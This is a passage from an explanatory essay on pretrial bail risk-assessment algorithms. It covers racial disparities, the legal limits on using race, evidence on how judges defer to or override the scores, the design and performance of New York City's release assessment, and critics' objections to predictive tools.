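Here μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, g₀ is the share of white defendants whom the algorithm recommends for release minus the share of Black defendants whom it recommends for release. The gap g₁ is the same difference among defendants who would commit misconduct.

No court record shows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Arnold and colleagues estimated this using the quasi-random assignment of judges. For each race, they compared misconduct among defendants released by stricter and more lenient judges, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

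At New York's actual release rate, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This accounts for about three quarters of the total gap of 10.4 points. A simpler regression model had a gap of 6.7 points between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Most of the algorithm's 8-point gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The estimates imply that it would release about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was statistically clear only at low release rates.

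The judges' gap was smaller. In the same cases, they released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite another study by the same three economists that attributes about two thirds of the judges' gap to discrimination, which would be roughly 5 points. By this measure, an algorithm that doesn't use race could increase discrimination. The true gap may also be larger than 8 points. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the study treats some defendants as equally likely to commit misconduct when they are not.

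Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, developed a correction for linear models, which add up a weighted list of inputs. In such a model, the gap between the average risk scores of Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential is

score gap = Σ Γₖ βₖ

Γₖ is the difference between the two groups in input k among people with the same misconduct potential, and βₖ is the weight the model gives that input. If Black defendants averaged half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and each conviction added 3 points of risk, convictions would add 1.5 points to the gap. The correction subtracts the extra half conviction from each Black defendant's record before fitting the model.

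A conventional, uncorrected model scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This gap is in predicted risk, so it is not comparable to the 8-point gap in release recommendations. The corrected model removed the gap in predicted risk and reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 12.1 percent. The authors attribute the gain in accuracy to a different feature of the new model, which also accounts for how jailed defendants would probably have behaved. Removing the gap generally worsens calibration. Because the estimated misconduct rate is higher for Black defendants, a given corrected score will tend to go with more misconduct among them than among white defendants.

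### The law on using race

The limits on jailing, the false-arrest remedy and the correction for linear models all require the algorithm or its builder to use race. With separate limits for each race, a court could jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same risk score, or the reverse. Arnold and colleagues note that the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution prohibits intentional unequal treatment of equally qualified Black and white people, including in bail decisions. But in their later paper they argue that judges risk breaking discrimination law if they release Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates. A court might therefore face a legal challenge whether it uses race to close the gap in release rates or leaves the gap open.

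Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that current law prohibits some of the designs they favor, but reply that the law was written with human bias in mind. Nobody can tell whether a judge used race to correct an injustice or to commit one, so the law tries to keep her from considering race at all. An auditor with access to an algorithm and its data can run the same cases with and without race and see what changes. They complain that the law does not guarantee auditors this access.

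This is a good argument for changing the law, but a court still cannot ignore the law. Mayson also objects that equalizing predictions by race means sorting people by risk within racial groups instead of assessing each person's risk. Unless the law changes, the simulation without group limits is probably the best guide to what a New York court could safely adopt, even though the Black share of the jail population rises slightly in that simulation.

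## Trials and tools in use: do the simulated gains appear?

The gains in the re-ranking simulation would appear in full only if judges always followed the algorithm's recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues left the question of when judges comply outside the scope of their paper, though they cited one old experiment in which judges received statistical advice. Courts that use risk scores have since provided more evidence.

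### Advice and deference

In 1981, researchers in Philadelphia randomly chose 8 of 16 judges to receive bail guidelines based on predictions of failures such as re-arrest. Together, the 16 judges handled 1,920 cases. The judges with guidelines made decisions that matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges did, and they released more people arrested for the least serious offenses and fewer high-risk defendants.

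Kleinberg and colleagues used this experiment to check whether judges were pursuing goals that court records omit, such as protecting a defendant's job or family. They reasoned that if judges were already balancing these goals against risk as well as they could, the judges would not need a new prediction and would ignore it. The judges changed their decisions, so Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges had been making mistakes.

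This is weak evidence of error. A judge may follow official guidelines because she thinks her court expects it, or because they protect her if a released defendant commits a crime. Because the guidelines were based on risk, following them for either reason would lead judges to release more low-risk people and jail more high-risk people. A fall in re-arrests with no rise in jailing would be better evidence that the judges had learned something. The experiment's effective sample was also small because the researchers randomized judges, not cases, so one or two unusual judges among the eight on each side could have swayed the result.

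A policy change in Kentucky later made it possible to separate deference from learning. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges already received a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, but no recommendation for those with high scores. The predictions stayed the same.

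Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants with low or moderate scores and for those with high scores. If, for example, the share who avoided money bail had risen by 15 percentage points in the first group and 3 points in the second, she would have attributed the 12-point difference to the recommendation. She also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a high score, before and after the change.

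The recommendations raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. Close to the cut-off, the share rose by about 50 percent. Better prediction can't explain this, because judges had no new predictions. Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendation because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. She infers this motive from the judges' decisions. But her result shows that judges can change their behavior a great deal without learning anything new about a defendant's risk, a possibility the Philadelphia argument overlooks.

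Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less. The effect of such reforms may not last. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky as an example of decisions returning to their old pattern within a few years.

### When judges override a score

Ludwig and Mullainathan do not think judges should always follow the algorithm, because what a judge sees in the courtroom may sometimes let her correct its mistakes. They call the question of when she should depart from it the override problem, and say nobody has fully solved it.

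Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges' overrides work in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial risk score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so judges were not penalized for being more lenient than the algorithm. If a judge released 80 percent of her defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct, again defined as missing court or re-arrest, with the misconduct expected from releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. They estimated what misconduct jailed defendants would have committed if released much as Arnold and colleagues had in New York.

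The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less successful ones and for defendants with similar records, so they seem to have made better use of information missing from the data. They did better than a model trained to imitate their decisions, while the less successful judges did worse than such a model, as the New York judges had. The less successful judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the less successful judges gave more weight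 to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

This supports the original study's claim that most judges predict poorly, and the evidence comes from a court where judges already had a risk score. It does not show whether the score helped them, because every judge had access to it. Testing that requires similar cases that judges decided without the score.

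*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. In 948 cases the judge saw the score and a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail, and in 943 the judge saw neither. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent when the judge had. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. A decision counted as wrong if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or did not demand it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

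Following the tool's recommendation in every case would have produced more wrong decisions about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, whether or not the judge had the score. The mid-Atlantic study made a different comparison, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this one. In the Wisconsin cases decided without the score, following the tool would have meant cash bail for 36.5 percent of defendants, compared with 25.2 percent under the judge. Most defendants behave well, so a stricter rule imposes bail unnecessarily in many cases, and the error rate counts each of these as heavily as a missed court date. The tool's poor result may come partly from a strict cut-off rather than a poor ranking of defendants. But a court that adopts a tool also gets its cut-offs, and the trial found no benefit from this tool. The trial could have missed a small benefit, since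 its figures are interim and the judge's decisions changed little.

### Bad tools or a bad idea?

In their 2021 article, Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that the record of such tools is disappointing. They cite a review that found 19 risk tools used in corrections were moderately accurate at best, and they point to places where a tool had no effect on jailing. They blame the people who build, buy and use the tools. Builders predict one outcome when judges care about several, test their tools without allowing for the selective labels problem, and give little thought to how a judge will use a score. Vendors know more about the product than the agencies that buy it. American regulators require randomized trials for a new medicine, but nothing similar for an algorithm that influences who goes to jail.

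The article calls for better regulation and cites a skin cancer study as evidence that better design can work. Researchers in that study tried several ways of showing an algorithm's output to doctors and found a combination that beat both the doctors and the algorithm working alone.

This thesis is hard to test because it can explain almost any failure. Its defenders can blame bad predictions on how a tool was built, and judges' disregard of a good tool on how it was introduced. The Wisconsin trial is not decisive, because Ludwig and Mullainathan could reply that the Public Safety Assessment was not designed for the priorities of any one place. They had already criticized that tool for miscalibration by race in Kentucky. A fairer test would take a tool that meets their standards, introduce it as they recommend, and compare randomly chosen cases with and without it. If rates of jailing and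 missed court dates were the same in both groups, that would be evidence against the thesis.

The obvious tool to check for the simulated gains is the one New York City introduced in November 2019, which Ludwig and Mullainathan present as a proof of concept. They are not neutral judges of it, because Ludwig led one of the two research teams that developed it. His team was at the University of Chicago's Crime Lab, which received support for the work from the Criminal Justice Agency, the nonprofit that runs the tool.

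### How the New York tool works

The new tool replaced a checklist that the agency had used since 2003. It uses logistic regression rather than the boosted trees from the bail study. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, explains that the builders chose this method so that people in court could check a score and correct it. The tool's success or failure is therefore only indirect evidence about the original algorithm.

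Every defendant starts with 25 points and can lose points on eight factors. These cover past bench warrants (usually issued when someone misses court), recent convictions, pending cases, time at the last two addresses, and whether the person has a phone. Someone whose only bench warrant was 18 months ago loses 4 points. If that person also has a pending case and no phone, they lose 3 more for each, which leaves a score of 15. The tool then recommends for or against release on recognizance (release on a promise to return), or advises the judge to consider all options.

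In tests on cases from 2014, the score had an AUC of 0.677. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who attended every court date has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who missed one. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The old checklist recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants. The new tool recommended it for more than 83 percent of each group. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare these figures with judges' decisions, using data from Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*. Their figures for judges count only release on recognizance. The last row of the table adds people whom judges placed on supervised release, which involves regular contact with a program but no bail.

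| Recommendation or decision | Black defendants | White defendants | White minus Black (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checklist recommends release | 31.7% | 41.1% | 9.4 |
| New tool recommends release | 83.9% | 83.5% | −0.4 |
| Judge releases on recognizance | 69.4% | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Judge releases with or without supervision | 84.1% | 87.5% | 3.4 |

Better prediction explains only part of the jump in recommendations. The builders wanted to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the number of missed court dates. In their test sample, 5,648 people facing misdemeanor charges had missed court under the existing system. They estimated that 5,836 would miss court with a cut-off of 12 points and 7,001 with a cut-off of 5, so they chose 12. They set stricter cut-offs of 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent felonies, because a single cut-off would have raised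 the number of missed court dates in violent felony cases by 41 percent. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the city government made the final choice of cut-offs.

The city could also have recommended release for 84 percent of defendants with the old checklist by lowering its cut-off. The checklist had been much stricter than the judges. In the bail study's data, 73.6 percent of defendants were free before trial, though some of them had paid bail. Much of the increase therefore brought the recommendations closer to what judges already did. To isolate the benefit of better prediction, one would have to compare missed court dates under the two tools at the same release rate. The lenient cut-offs may also have helped to close the racial gap, since a tool that recommends release for nearly everyone leaves less room for a gap.

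### What New York judges did with it

Peterson's data cover 25,300 cases between November 2019 and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the courts. The state's bail reform took effect on January 1, 2020, so the judges' release rates don't isolate the tool's effect. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency had planned to compare courtroom observations from before and after the tool's launch, but the new law would make that comparison hard to interpret too.

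A larger study suggests that judges often ignored the tool or disagreed with it. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. When the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. In 41 percent of those violent felony cases, they set bail or refused release.

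The racial gap was also much larger in these cases than the 3 points in Ludwig and Mullainathan's article. When the tool recommended release in violent felony cases, judges released 43 percent of white defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants on recognizance. Adjusting for charges, criminal history and other factors reduced the gap from 17 points to 9. Judges seemed to count old warrants, convictions and unstable housing against defendants even though the score already accounted for them.

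Goh and colleagues treat these departures as errors, because New York law makes return to court the purpose of bail, and people facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to return. But the judges may have been thinking about danger. They followed 11 percent of release recommendations when the violent felony was a firearm or weapons charge, compared with 48 percent when it was assault. A more accurate forecast of court attendance would not persuade a judge worried about a shooting. The study also cannot establish whether judges looked at the recommendations.

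The tool has continued to predict well. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz tested it on cases from 2022 and 2023 in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025). According to Goh and colleagues, the AUC was 0.796, and 90 percent of the released defendants whom the tool had recommended for release attended every court date. The factors and points had not changed since 2019, so the higher AUC probably reflects a different mix of released defendants.

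The tool is still in use. In March 2026 the New York City Criminal Justice Agency updated the appearance rates it shows to judges. The table compares the builders' original estimates with those in the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026).

| Score | Attend every date, original estimate | Attend every date, 2026 guide | Charges for which the tool recommends release |
|---|---|---|---|
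| 25 | 93% | 96% | All |
| 23–24 | 89% | 93% | All |
| 21–22 | 87% | 89% | All |
| 19–20 | 82% | 83% | All |
| 16–18 | 76% | 72% | Misdemeanors, nonviolent felonies |
| 12–15 | 71% | 62% | Misdemeanors |
| 9–11 | 63% | 48% | None |
| 7–8 | 57% | 42% | None |
| 4–6 | 50% | 33% | None |
| 0–3 | 42% | 30% | None |

The score now separates people more sharply than its builders expected. But they chose the cut-offs to match the number of missed court dates in 2014, using rates that no longer hold. The tool still recommends release for someone with a misdemeanor charge and a score of 12 to 15, although the chance that such a person will miss at least one date has risen from 29 to 38 percent. This may be reasonable for a minor charge, but how much risk to accept is a judgment that a more accurate formula could not make for the city.

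### Is better prediction the right aim?

Some critics would object to a risk score even if it predicted well and judges followed it. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organizations signed a statement opposing pretrial risk tools. They wanted courts to end money bail and jail fewer people, but without using risk scores. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support in 2020 because of their effects on racial equity. It still finds New York's tool useful for criticizing judges. In *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, an article on the institute's website, Shang (2025) reports that the city's judges do not follow the tool's recommendations and do not treat racial groups consistently.

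The computer scientist Ben Green made a fuller case in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020). He argues that using the tools treats mass jailing as a problem of inaccurate judges, when the deeper problem is the laws and practices that allow courts to jail so many people. A score can make those practices look scientific and draw attention away from changing them. Green criticizes risk assessment as a strategy for reform, not the New York study in particular.

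New York's experience gives Green's argument some support. The 2020 law removed cash bail from entire categories of cases regardless of the defendant's score, while judges often departed from the tool's advice in the violent felony cases where they could still set bail. But such a law leaves those cases to judges, who have to make some prediction with or without a score. Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a score as a substitute for changing the law, but a weaker reason to deny judges a better forecast in the remaining cases.

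*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, criticizes the wider practice of making decisions about people by predicting what they will do. It objects, among other things, that an accurate prediction may not identify the best action, since a defendant who is likely to miss court may need only a reminder. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that agencies often assign social programs to the people at highest risk when they should look for those who would benefit most. Ludwig and Mullainathan see this as a mistake that a careful builder can avoid, while Wang and her coauthors think such flaws recur across this class of tools.

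In New York, judges who do not set bail can still impose supervision. ideas42 (2021), the behavioral design firm that worked on the New York tool, warns that overusing supervision can extend official control over people's lives. In the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges imposed supervision on nearly 30 percent of defendants.

Ludwig continued to defend algorithms in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), written with Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan. They compared the benefits of several algorithms, including one in criminal justice, with their net cost to the government, and concluded that each would save the government more than it cost while also benefiting the public. They called for more spending on developing and testing the algorithms, rather than treating this as proof that governments should adopt them widely. A bail algorithm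 saves a city money on jail only if it leads judges to release people they would otherwise have held, and no randomized trial has yet shown that New York's tool does this.
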